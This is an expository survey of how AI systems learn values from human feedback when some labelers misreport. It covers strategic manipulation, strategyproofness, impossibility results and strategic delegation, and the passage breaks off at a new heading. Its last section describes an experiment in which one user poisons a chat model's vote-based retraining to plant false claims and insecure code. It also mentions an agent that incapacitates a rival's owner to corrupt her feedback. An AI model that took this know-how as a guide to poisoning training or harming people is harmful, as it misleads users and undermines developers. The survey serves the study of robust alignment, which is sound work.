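# Learning values from human feedback when some people misreport

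## How systems learn values from people, and how people can misreport

Many AI systems learn what people want from people's reactions to their outputs. Developers can rarely write a formula for a good answer, so they collect feedback: comparisons ("which of these two is better?"), ratings, or demonstrations in which a person does the task herself. A learning algorithm uses the feedback to infer how much people value different outputs, and further training makes the system more likely to produce the ones they value. The usual method for chat assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) name OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as a landmark of the method.

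The principals of such a system are the people who give it feedback and whom it should serve. A principal misreports when her feedback differs from what her own values and knowledge imply. The standard methods treat every answer as a sincere, if noisy, sign of what the person prefers.

That assumption is fairly safe with a single principal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled value learning as a game between a person, who knows the reward function (the rule that assigns a value to each outcome), and a robot, which does not. Both receive the person's reward, so she gains nothing by misleading the robot. But the best way to teach it may differ from what she would do on her own. In one of their examples, a person makes two office items, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one sort. Suppose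 she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. On her own, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed she was acting this way would learn only that she prefers paperclips, guess that the preference is strong, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in her own round to gain 4.1 in the robot's.

When two principals have different wishes, either can use the same freedom to shape their feedback for their own gain at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left that case for later work and compared it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own ends.

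### The stages of the pipeline

A system that learns from many principals works as a pipeline. Each stage has its own input and output and, in better designs, its own guarantee. *Whose?*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, divides the pipeline into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision.

Elicitation determines who may give feedback and how much each person's feedback counts. For language models, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, working inside a managed data operation. A system open to the public, such as the video-scoring platform described in *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), needs a rule for voting rights, which are the weights given to each person's feedback. If nobody sets weights, a person's influence depends on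 how many labels they supply. An annotator who supplies 5,000 of 50,000 labels has a tenth of the influence, and *Whose?* observes that high-volume annotators do dominate RLHF data.

At the learning stage, the designer fits a preference model, a function that predicts which outputs a person would favour. She can fit a separate model for each principal or one pooled model for everybody. Separate models need enough data from each principal, but they preserve the record of who gave which labels. A pooled model needs only a few labels from each principal, but it merges everyone's labels, so later stages can no longer cap any one principal's influence.

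Aggregation combines many people's inferred preferences into one set of scores or one policy (the rule the trained system uses to choose its outputs). With separate models, the designer has to pick an aggregation rule, such as a mean or a median. With a pooled model, the fitting procedure does the aggregation, and the designer may never have thought about which rule it applies. The last stage, decision, covers training the policy and deciding when the system should defer to what people have asked for.

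### From comparisons to rewards

Most of this work rests on one statistical model of how people compare things, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each output has a hidden reward r, a number that stands for how much the person values it, and the probability that she prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

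If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a person picks A is about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5. Under this model, some contradiction is therefore expected even among sincere people, who pick the worse answer about 27 times in 100 when the difference is 1.

A system learns from labels by using the formula in reverse, inferring the difference between two options from people's choices. Suppose 73 of 100 people label A as better. The difference that makes these labels most likely is ln(73/27), or 0.99. If ten of the 73 flip their answers, the count becomes 63 to 37 and the inferred difference falls to ln(63/37), or 0.53. Ten false labels in a hundred therefore remove nearly half of the difference. This is a toy case with a single pair. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that, in trained reward models, between a sixth and a third of the labels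 had to be corrupted to halve the reward signal.

Two properties of the model matter for misreporting. First, comparisons show only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and a rule that combines several people's rewards must first put them on a common scale. Second, a real reward model calculates each answer's reward instead of storing it separately. In Liu and colleagues' version, a language model converts each prompt and answer into a long list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features, with the same weights used for all comparisons. A false label on one prompt therefore shifts the scores of answers to prompts that nobody labelled.

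### What RLHF and DPO do with the data

RLHF as Liu and colleagues describe it has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. They then fit a reward model to comparisons, as above. Finally they adjust the policy π to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the fine-tuned model from the first step and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's answers have drifted from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that chases reward without restraint will exploit its errors.

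For a given reward model, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. Policy training can therefore magnify the effect of a false label. With the gap of 0.99 from the example and a τ of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 21,000. With the ten flipped labels, the factor is about 200. A larger τ weakens the effect of both false and true labels.

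Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Solving the expression above for the reward gives τ × log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Without a reward model, an auditor has no set of scores to check for signs of tampering before the policy learns from them.

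When the labels come from many people, DPO also acts as a voting rule. *Aggregation*, another chapter of the Stanford textbook, shows that under ideal conditions DPO favours answers according to their Borda score, the share of head-to-head comparisons an answer would win against alternatives from the starting model. The result requires comparison pairs that come from the starting model and labels that fit Bradley-Terry, and the chapter notes that both conditions often fail in practice. Still, the result illustrates that fitting a model to pooled labels is a kind of election, in which people can vote insincerely.

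### What counts as a misreport

Whether an answer is a misreport depends on what the designer wanted it for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment by applying a rulebook at a scale the designers could not manage themselves. They may provide independent evidence about some fact, moral or otherwise. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide how the system should behave. An annotator who enjoys sarcasm but marks it down to follow the guidelines has done her job if she was meant to extend the designers' judgment, but has misreported if she was meant to represent the public.

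The definition also assumes that people have a preference that they could misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. An annotator who must rate a routine greeting for harmfulness will give a meaningless number. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices between texts in an experiment, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. So on some questions, the sincere answer one would compare a lie against is not very firm. It is firmer when one answer is plainly better than the other, which Ghafouri and colleagues concede is true of many RLHF comparisons.

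### Seven sources of conflicting feedback

Two contradictory labels look the same in a dataset whatever caused the contradiction, but the remedy depends on the cause. We can distinguish the causes by asking what the labeler wants, what she knows, and which parts of the data she controls.

| Source | What the person wants | What she knows | What she controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere disagreement | A system that suits her values | Her own values | Usually labels only |
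| Random error | To answer correctly | Her own values, but she slips on this item | Usually labels only |
| Carelessness | To finish with little effort | Little about the item, which she may not have read | Usually labels only |
| Strategic misreporting | A policy closer to her own preferences | Her preferences, and perhaps how others answer and how the rule combines answers | Labels; also prompts if she is a user |
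| Malice | A system that fails or does harm | In the worst case, the data and the training method | Anything from labels to whole examples |
| Collusion | Whatever the group has agreed on | What the other members will report | The feedback of every member |
| Fake accounts | More weight than one person should have | How the system admits people | Many identities at once |

People can sincerely disagree without anyone misreporting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. People may also disagree about what a word means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A designer who treats all such disagreement as error will train the system to ignore minority views.

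Errors in feedback average out only if they are random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that an annotator's state can bias their judgments in one direction, and that this bias can remain in the combined data even when annotators work independently. For instance, if everyone is tired by late afternoon and tired people prefer short answers, collecting more afternoon labels will not remove the bias.

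Carelessness, unlike error, can be fixed with more effort. It can have large effects even when nobody means harm. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily the right ones, though, because an inconsistent annotator may be careless or may be thinking hard about a question without having a settled view.

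A strategic principal can be the most consistent person in the dataset. Suppose she values A over B by 1. Honest labels would favour A about 73 times in 100. If she picks A all 100 times, the fitted gap between A and B grows without limit, or up to any cap the fitting procedure imposes. No single label looks wrong, and a consistency test would rate her highly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) warn of this sort of behaviour, in which labellers misreport to reinforce narratives they favour.

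Malicious principals differ in their aims and often in how much of the data they control. Someone with access only to labels can flip them. A user who writes her own prompts can also choose the subject on which to mislead the system. Someone who contributes whole examples can write the prompt, answers and label, so she can plant a poisoned example, a training item falsified to change what the model learns. An attack that requires control of the prompt does not threaten a project whose developers write every prompt, so anyone who makes a claim about damage should state what the attacker controlled.

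People with any of these motives can increase the number of misreports by colluding with others or creating fake accounts. Colluders have to find each other and keep to their agreement. Someone who uses fake accounts avoids both problems but has to get the accounts past any checks the system makes at sign-up. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years as an indication of the scale of the problem.

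### Strategic and adversarial models

Researchers have turned this variety into two main mathematical models, and a guarantee under one says little about the other.

In the strategic model, each principal has her own reward function and reports whatever makes the final policy best for her. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each labeller a fixed set of examples, and she can misreport only by labelling them as though she had a different reward function. The aim is a rule that gives her no reason to misreport.

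The adversarial model ignores why people misreport and considers how bad the result can get if some share ε of the data is arbitrarily false. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, presents Huber's classical form, in which the data come from a mixture (1 − ε)F₀ + εH, where F₀ is the honest distribution and H can be any distribution. If the honest mean is zero and 1% of the data sits at 1,000, the mixture has mean 10, and moving that 1% further out can shift the mean by any amount. Kleine Buening and colleagues, in distinguishing their own model from other work on RLHF, note that some authors let the adversary only flip labels, while others also let it alter the examples.

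Incentives can change what a strategic principal does, but against an adversary one can only limit the damage. Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can gain by misreporting, so a person who wants the system to do harm does best by honestly asking for harm, and her report still counts. Conversely, a method designed for adversaries that tolerates 10% false data offers no protection if every principal exaggerates a little, because then all the data is false.

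Malicious people can also make up a much larger share of the people scoring one item than of all voters. Ten malicious people among a thousand are 1% of the voters. If the only people who score a video are three of them and two honest people, 60% of its scores are false. Allouah and colleagues focus on this situation, which they expect wherever there is far more to judge than honest people can cover.

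### Three measures of robustness

Five principals score the same answer, and their reports are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 5. If the principal who reported 6 reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 23.8 and the median stays at 5.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of false reports that can move a result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. For the mean of n reports it is 1/n, which is one in five for five reports and shrinks towards zero as n grows. For the median, *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives it as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is three in five for five reports. Two liars can still raise the median to 6 by replacing the 4 and one of the 5s with enormous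 numbers, but moving it arbitrarily far takes a third.

The breakdown point doesn't reflect that small shift from 5 to 6, because it concerns only unlimited errors. Errors on a scale from 0 to 10 are always limited, so statisticians have to adapt the definition, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes. For ratings on this scale, the definition needs a threshold for how large an error counts as breakdown.

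Lipschitz resilience also bounds small shifts in the result. A rule is Lipschitz resilient with constant L if the result moves by at most L for each unit of voting right that someone adds, removes or changes. With L = 0.1, adding twenty false voters with one unit each shifts a score by at most 2, however many honest people have voted. If existing voters swap honest reports for false ones, the bound doubles, because each swap is equivalent to one removal and one addition. This guarantee depends on the number of false voters rather than their share, which is what the breakdown point measures, so it is useful for items that few people have scored.

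Allouah and colleagues, who introduced the definition, proved that neither the mean nor the median satisfies it. The median fails when opinion is split. If four voters report 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, a fifth can make the median 0 by reporting 0, or 1,000 by reporting 1,000. The fifth voter's influence grows with the distance between the two camps. So one person can decide the outcome even under a rule with the best breakdown point in its class.

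The third measure is the incentive to misreport. Whatever the others report, a rule is strategyproof if no principal can gain by misreporting, and ε-strategyproof if none can gain more than ε. (This ε is an amount of benefit, not the share of false data above.) In the five-report example, suppose the person who reported 6 wants the result as close to 6 as possible. If the rule is the mean and she reports honestly, the result is 1 point away. If she reports 11, the mean becomes 6, so she gains 1 point, and the mean is not ε-strategyproof for any ε below 1. If the rule is the median, the result stays at 5 whatever she reports.

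For RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues require that a principal gain at most ε in expected reward from the trained policy by labelling as if she held other values, rather than labelling honestly. They allow some gain because ruling it out entirely (exact strategyproofness) can leave the group as a whole much worse off.

A rule that ignored all five reports and always returned 5 would score perfectly on all of these measures. Its breakdown point is 1, its L is zero, and nobody can gain by lying. Anyone reporting a rule's robustness therefore also needs to report how well the rule serves people when they all tell the truth.

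## Why a person can gain by misreporting, and what preventing it costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how misreporting pays with an example small enough to work by hand.

Two people label answers for a system that will choose between two actions, a and b. Each action has two features, say brevity and warmth. A person's reward for an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. Person 1 cares only about brevity and person 2 only about warmth, so their true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Action a has features (1/2, 1/2) and action b has (3/4, 0).

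| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Person 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Person 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if person 1 lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The learning method here is Pessimistic Social Welfare, from Zhong and colleagues. It fits a separate reward function to each person and picks the policy with the highest total reward, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. With plenty of data, the caution stops mattering. If both people are honest, the method picks a, and each person gets 1/2. If person 1 labels as though she disliked warmth, it picks b, and she gets 3/4 while person 2 gets nothing.

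Person 1 doesn't have to misstate her view of brevity. Given two answers that differ only by one unit of warmth, someone indifferent to warmth would choose each half the time. To imitate the weights (1, −1), Person 1 picks the warmer answer about 27 times in 100, which would look to an auditor like a mild preference for a cooler tone.

Limiting how strongly each person can report her preferences doesn't stop her from gaining by misreporting. Suppose the designer caps the length of each person's weights (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) at 1. That rules out (1, −1), but (0.45, −0.89) is within the cap and still gets b chosen. Person 2 can retaliate, but if she answers (1, −1) with (−1, 1), the two reports cancel out and the system learns nothing about either person.

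The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the policy under which the least satisfied person does best. If person 2's weights are instead (1/2, 1/2), action a gives both people 1/2, while b gives 3/4 to person 1 and 3/8 to person 2, so the method picks a. If person 1 again reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, and the method picks b.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, adapt a classical test that explains both cases. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person her favourite of the outcomes she could bring about by changing her report. Person 1 could bring about either action and preferred b, but her honest report led to a. Any rule that chooses a for person 2's sake when person 1 could get b by misreporting gives person 1 a reason to lie.

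### How much one liar can cost everyone else

In the two-person example, the lie reduces total reward by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues state in Proposition 3.4 that one liar among k labelers can eliminate almost all of the total reward by overstating her interest in a feature that matters to nobody.

In an example with eleven labelers, weights are again capped at length 1. Ten labelers each put a weight of 0.1 on feature 1, and the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on feature 2. Nobody cares about feature 3. Action a has 0.9999 of feature 1 and nothing else, while action b has 0.01 of feature 2 and 0.99995 of feature 3. With honest reports, a totals 0.9999 and b totals 0.01, so the method picks a and the eleventh labeler gets nothing. If she instead labels as though she cared only about feature 3, b appears to be worth 0.99995, slightly more than a, and wins. The group loses 99% of its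 welfare, while she gains 0.01. The loss approaches 100% as b's amount of feature 2 shrinks toward zero.

We think this result is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the other ten people caring so little. If each of them had put a weight of 1 on feature 1, action a would have totalled about 10, and no report within the cap could have changed the outcome. More generally, if weights have length at most B and features have length at most L, one person's lie can change the apparent difference between two actions by at most 4BL, so it can lower the group's total by at most 4BL, or 4BL/k per person. Kleine Buening and colleagues put the loss at nearly BL however many labelers there are, but they define welfare as the average of the rewards and use the sum in their proof. With the average, the loss in their example is about BL/k. The proportion lost is the same either way. A lone liar therefore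 does the most harm in a small group, or on a question the others hardly care about.

### The impossibility argument

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can both remove the incentive to lie and serve the group well in every case. Their argument uses a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently.

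The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick one winner, where voters may hold any ranking. If at least three options can win, either the rule has a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter can gain by misreporting. Majority vote between two options avoids this problem, since voting for the one you like less can only help it win. With three options, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by backing her second choice. Under Borda scoring, which DPO approximates, she can also rank the strongest rival last.

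The proof turns a strategyproof RLHF method into a voting rule and shows that the voting rule has to be a bad one:

1. Start with any election with k voters and m options. Build an RLHF problem with a single prompt, k labelers and m possible answers, one for each option. Give every answer a feature of its own, so that a labeler's weight on that feature is simply her reward for that answer.
2. Turn each voter's ranking into rewards. Her first choice is worth 1, her second 1 − δ, and her j-th choice δ(m − j), where δ is tiny. She is almost as happy with her second choice as with her first and gets next to nothing from the rest.
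3. Run the RLHF method and declare its answer the winner. If no labeler can gain by misreporting, no voter can gain either.
4. By the theorem, the voting rule then has a dictator or never elects more than two of the options.
5. Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator. Let her rank answer 1 first and answer 2 second, and let everyone else rank answer 2 first and answer 1 last. The method picks answer 1, which is worth 1 in total. Answer 2 would have been worth almost k.
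6. Suppose instead that only two answers can ever win. Choose an election in which everybody's top two are other answers. The winner is then worth almost nothing to anyone.

Averaged over labelers, the dictator's choice is worth 1/k and the best choice almost 1. In the worst case, therefore, a strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k (Theorem 3.5) and achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare (Corollary 3.6). With ten labelers, that limit is a tenth. More data won't help, because the limit holds even when the method learns everyone's reported rewards perfectly.

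Both results describe the worst case. Every strategyproof method does this badly on some problem, but may still do well on most. With a hundred labelers and rewards on the scale used in this proof, one liar can reduce welfare under a welfare-maximising method by at most about 0.06 per person, whereas using a strategyproof method can reduce it by 0.99. If only a few people in a large group are strategic, the designer may do better to tolerate them. This no longer holds when everybody exaggerates, because the possible loss grows with the number of liars.

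### Does the result depend on linear rewards?

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume throughout that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption does not restrict the possible rewards in the impossibility proof, because once every answer has its own feature, a weighted sum can express any set of rewards. People can therefore hold any ranking, as the theorem requires.

Real systems have far more possible answers than features, so people can't hold every possible ranking of the answers. For example, suppose answers differ only in length and each person's reward is a positive or negative weight times the length. Everyone's favourite is then either the longest answer or the shortest. A majority vote between those two is strategyproof and has no dictator.

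Wojtowicz and colleagues generalise this idea. They treat a deployed system as making many separate choices between two answers, and assume that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. Each person's reported weights on those features then imply a vote on every query. A "voting-by-issues" rule can use those votes to settle each query in any way, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. All such rules are strategyproof, and when everyone agrees, they give everyone what she wants. Exaggerating a preference doesn't help because a vote records only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly she prefers it.

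Ignoring the strength of preferences can reduce total welfare. One rule that ignores it is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what she wants. She has no reason to lie, since her report matters only if the rule picks her, and then honesty gets her the best result. But suppose a change would lower one person's welfare by 1,000 and raise that of each of ninety-nine others by 1. Random dictatorship makes the change 99 times in 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that cases of this kind can leave it with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. They then computed its results on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. It lost only a limited fraction of the optimum, because small groups with intense preferences were not facing large majorities with weak ones. We think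 this is the best available evidence that the worst case is not the usual one, though the welfare figures come from fitted linear preferences and omit whatever the chosen features leave out.

More surprisingly, the same paper shows that ordinary RLHF with pooled labels can be strategyproof. Suppose the training comparisons have the same mix as the choices the deployed system will face, and each labeler always picks the answer she prefers. Then the fitted model has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a labeler at random for each query and following her choice, so every false label lowers the liar's own expected reward. The examples above differ because their methods fit each person separately and weigh the strength of her preferences, which is what person 1 faked.

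This result is unsafe to rely on in practice because it requires the deployed model to choose between answers with the same probabilities as the fitted model, and policy training with a small τ makes those probabilities much more extreme. Noise in the labels also lets a labeler gain by answering more consistently than she honestly would.

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. Under that assumption, taking the median of people's fitted weights leaves them little to gain from lying.

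### Does it cover randomized policies?

Language models usually sample their answers, so a result that covered only fixed choices would be of limited use. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their result with Gibbard's 1978 theorem on voting rules that involve chance. As they state the theorem, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and "duples", rules that can only choose between two fixed options.

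The proof then uses an election in which each voter has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, worth almost 1 to everyone. Dictators never choose this option because it is no one's favourite, and duples rarely choose it if any of a great many options could have been the shared second choice. The best option therefore almost never wins, which gives the ratio of 1/k.

This step has a gap. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) states the 1978 theorem with a wider class of rules in place of dictatorships. Under these "unilateral" rules, one person chooses from a menu of lotteries. For example, a rule could pick a voter at random and toss a coin between her two favourites. Nobody can gain by lying, because no other pair would suit the chosen voter better. In the election just described, this rule elects the shared second choice half the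 time and achieves about half of the best possible welfare, however many voters there are.

We can repair the argument for this rule by giving each voter two private favourites that are worthless to everyone else, and moving the shared option down to third place while keeping it worth almost 1. The coin-toss rule then never elects the shared option, and total welfare falls back to about 1 out of k. But a proof for all randomized methods would have to cover every possible menu of lotteries, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for people who care about expected reward is a long-standing open problem. We think the 1/k bound is established for deterministic policies and plausible, but not fully proven, for random ones.

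### Demonstrations that cost something

People can also teach a system by demonstrating a task. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extend the assistance game used in the paperclip example from one person to several. Each person works for a while, then the robot infers their rewards from what they did and acts to maximise the sum.

Fickinger and colleagues use Gibbard's broader condition instead of honesty, because even a sincere teacher may depart from her usual behaviour. A mechanism meets this condition, and is called "straightforward", if each person has a course of action that is best for her whatever the others do. When people give little weight to the rewards they earn while demonstrating, the only straightforward deterministic mechanisms are again dictatorships and duples, so switching from labels to demonstrations does not by itself avoid the problem.

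They also attacked maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard inference method. Given pooled demonstrations, it fits rewards that lead the robot to match, on average, the features of the demonstrated behaviour. A strategic person works out how the others will shift that average and exaggerates in the opposite direction. If she wants the robot to spend 60% of its time on a task and the only other demonstrator spends 20%, she spends 100%, which brings the average to 60%.

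In their experiment, two people gave demonstrations on a small grid whose squares had three features. The second person's weights on those features were (0.9, 1, 0). When the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), the second did best by acting on her own preferences. When the first person's weights were (0, 0, 1), the second did better by taking a misleading path. A follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration if it knows what the other people will demonstrate, so designers can't count on the calculation being too hard.

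Unlike someone who provides labels, a demonstrator is affected by the results of her own actions. Let β be the weight she gives to those results relative to the robot's later actions. The follow-up paper proves that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M and β is greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward. For example, when each demonstration is a single action, she loses at least β by choosing anything but her favourite and can gain at most M from the robot.

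When rewards can take any value, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best action and a worse one. If she values two actions almost equally, γ is close to zero, so the guarantee requires a very large β and is of little use. In the paperclip example, a person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. To discourage that departure, her own round would have to count about 205 times as much as the robot's.

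Smaller penalties still help prevent misreporting. Take a plurality vote among three people and three options, with ties broken at random and each person's rewards adding up to 1. A voter can gain by abandoning her favourite only when the other two votes are split between her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, so she gains by switching to her second choice if it is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible reward functions. If she must also live with the option she votes for (β = 1), the share falls to a ninth. The earlier paper gives the reduction as one ninth, but working through the case gives two ninths, which agrees with the follow-up. In the grid experiment, it took a β of more than 100 to make the strategic person honest.

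Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. In under 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because the pranksters would have faced consequences for what they wrote. This is speculation, though reasonable. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a similar disadvantage for a person who prefers sustainable options but pretends not to, while a regulator uses her choices to set her incentives. To keep up the pretence, she has to choose options she likes less.

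An annotator who marks a chat assistant's worse answer as better loses almost nothing from the label itself, so β is close to zero and the impossibility results apply in full. A designer who wants lying to carry a penalty has to add one, for instance through payments.

### Misleading an agent that serves only you

A person who is the only user of a system has no reason to mislead it if nobody else reacts to what it does. But if the system competes or bargains with other people's agents, she may want it to pursue a goal other than her own because of how the others will respond. Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers wrote about it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd analyzed it for firms in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

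The owners of two competing firms each hire a manager. The owners want profit, but they can pay their managers for a mix of profit and sales. A manager paid partly for sales acts as though production were cheaper than it is, so he produces more. If the rival manager knows this, he cuts his own output to keep the price from falling too far, which benefits the first manager's owner.

We assume that the price falls in a straight line as total output rises, and we scale the units so that the margin over cost is 1 minus total output. The table shows the outcome when each manager chooses his output in response to the other's.

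| What the owners tell their managers | Outputs | Margin | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give true goals | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 |
| Only owner 1 distorts | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| Both distort | 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/25 and 2/25 |

In the second row, owner 1 has her manager act as though each unit cost 1/4 less than it does, which is her best distortion against an honest rival. Her profit rises from 0.111 to 0.125. Owner 2 can do the same, and when each owner picks her best distortion given the other's, both managers act as though each unit cost 1/5 less than it does. Each firm then earns 0.08, which is 28% less than if both owners had been truthful. Neither owner can raise her profit by becoming truthful alone.

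The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, owners do best to make their managers less aggressive. Prices rise, and both firms earn more than they would with truthful instructions. Sklivas (1987) reached similar conclusions for both kinds of competition in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. The incentive to distort shrinks as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has none. Distortion works only if rival managers know about the distorted goals or learn of them through repeated play, since a secret distortion would not change their behaviour.

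In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who use software agents that learn to play a repeated game on their behalf, as in online auctions. They find that users generally have incentives to misreport their parameters to their own agents, and that the outcomes can be very different from those predicted by assuming users are truthful.

One person's agent may also corrupt another person's feedback. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes an agent that incapacitates a rival agent's owner so that the rival learns nothing about what she wants. The owner does not choose to withhold her feedback, so changing her incentives would not prevent its loss.

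Strategic delegation can reward misreporting even when the aggregation rule is strategyproof. An agent with one principal is a dictatorship in Gibbard's sense, and dictatorships are strategyproof. The owners in the table still gain by misleading their agents, because strategyproofness is defined by comparing policies as though the rest of the world stayed the same. A better aggregation rule can't remove this incentive, because it comes from how other agents respond to what the trained system does after aggregation.

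## What false feedback does to trained language models

Researchers measure the damage from false feedback by deliberately corrupting part of a training set and comparing the resulting model with one trained on clean data. The results depend heavily on whether the false reporter controls only prompts and votes, the labels, or whole examples.

### Users who control prompts and votes

Some companies retrain their chat assistants on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This looks fairly safe, because users can't write the answers that enter the training data and each user casts a tiny fraction of the votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could change the answers everybody else gets.

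The attacker has no special access. She chooses prompts and votes on the answers, but the model writes them, so she can reward a false claim only when the model produces it. This restricted her little, because two open models with about 7 billion parameters often produced the claim she wanted, Zephyr-7B-beta in 68% of attempts and Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%.

The main experiments retrained Zephyr with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from up or down votes on single responses instead of from pairs. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. Given a true and a false statement about such inventions, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After retraining, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker's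 prompts were closer to the test questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have detected the poisoning.

Under the weaker version of the attack, the model picked the false statement 51% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing between two statements. The attack may only have made the model unsure, so we would not take this result as evidence that it believes in wags.

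The results for false financial news are stronger. The model went from choosing the false headline 34% of the time to choosing it 81% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

When the researchers instead asked an open-ended question about what a wag was, models trained on up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% poisoned, answered much as they had before. The false news also had little effect on open-ended answers. In a preliminary run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was the exception, since 200 poisoned examples were enough to put a security flaw into 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already does than to make it contradict what it has learned.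 Plenty of code on the internet has this security flaw, but no text describes wags.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. With the same 10% of poisoned data, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but their figures don't support that. We think the paper shows that one user can influence which option a small model chooses, and can make an existing bad behavior more common. It offers little evidence that she can teach the model a new belief that it will state without being offered it as an option.

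### Annotators who control labels

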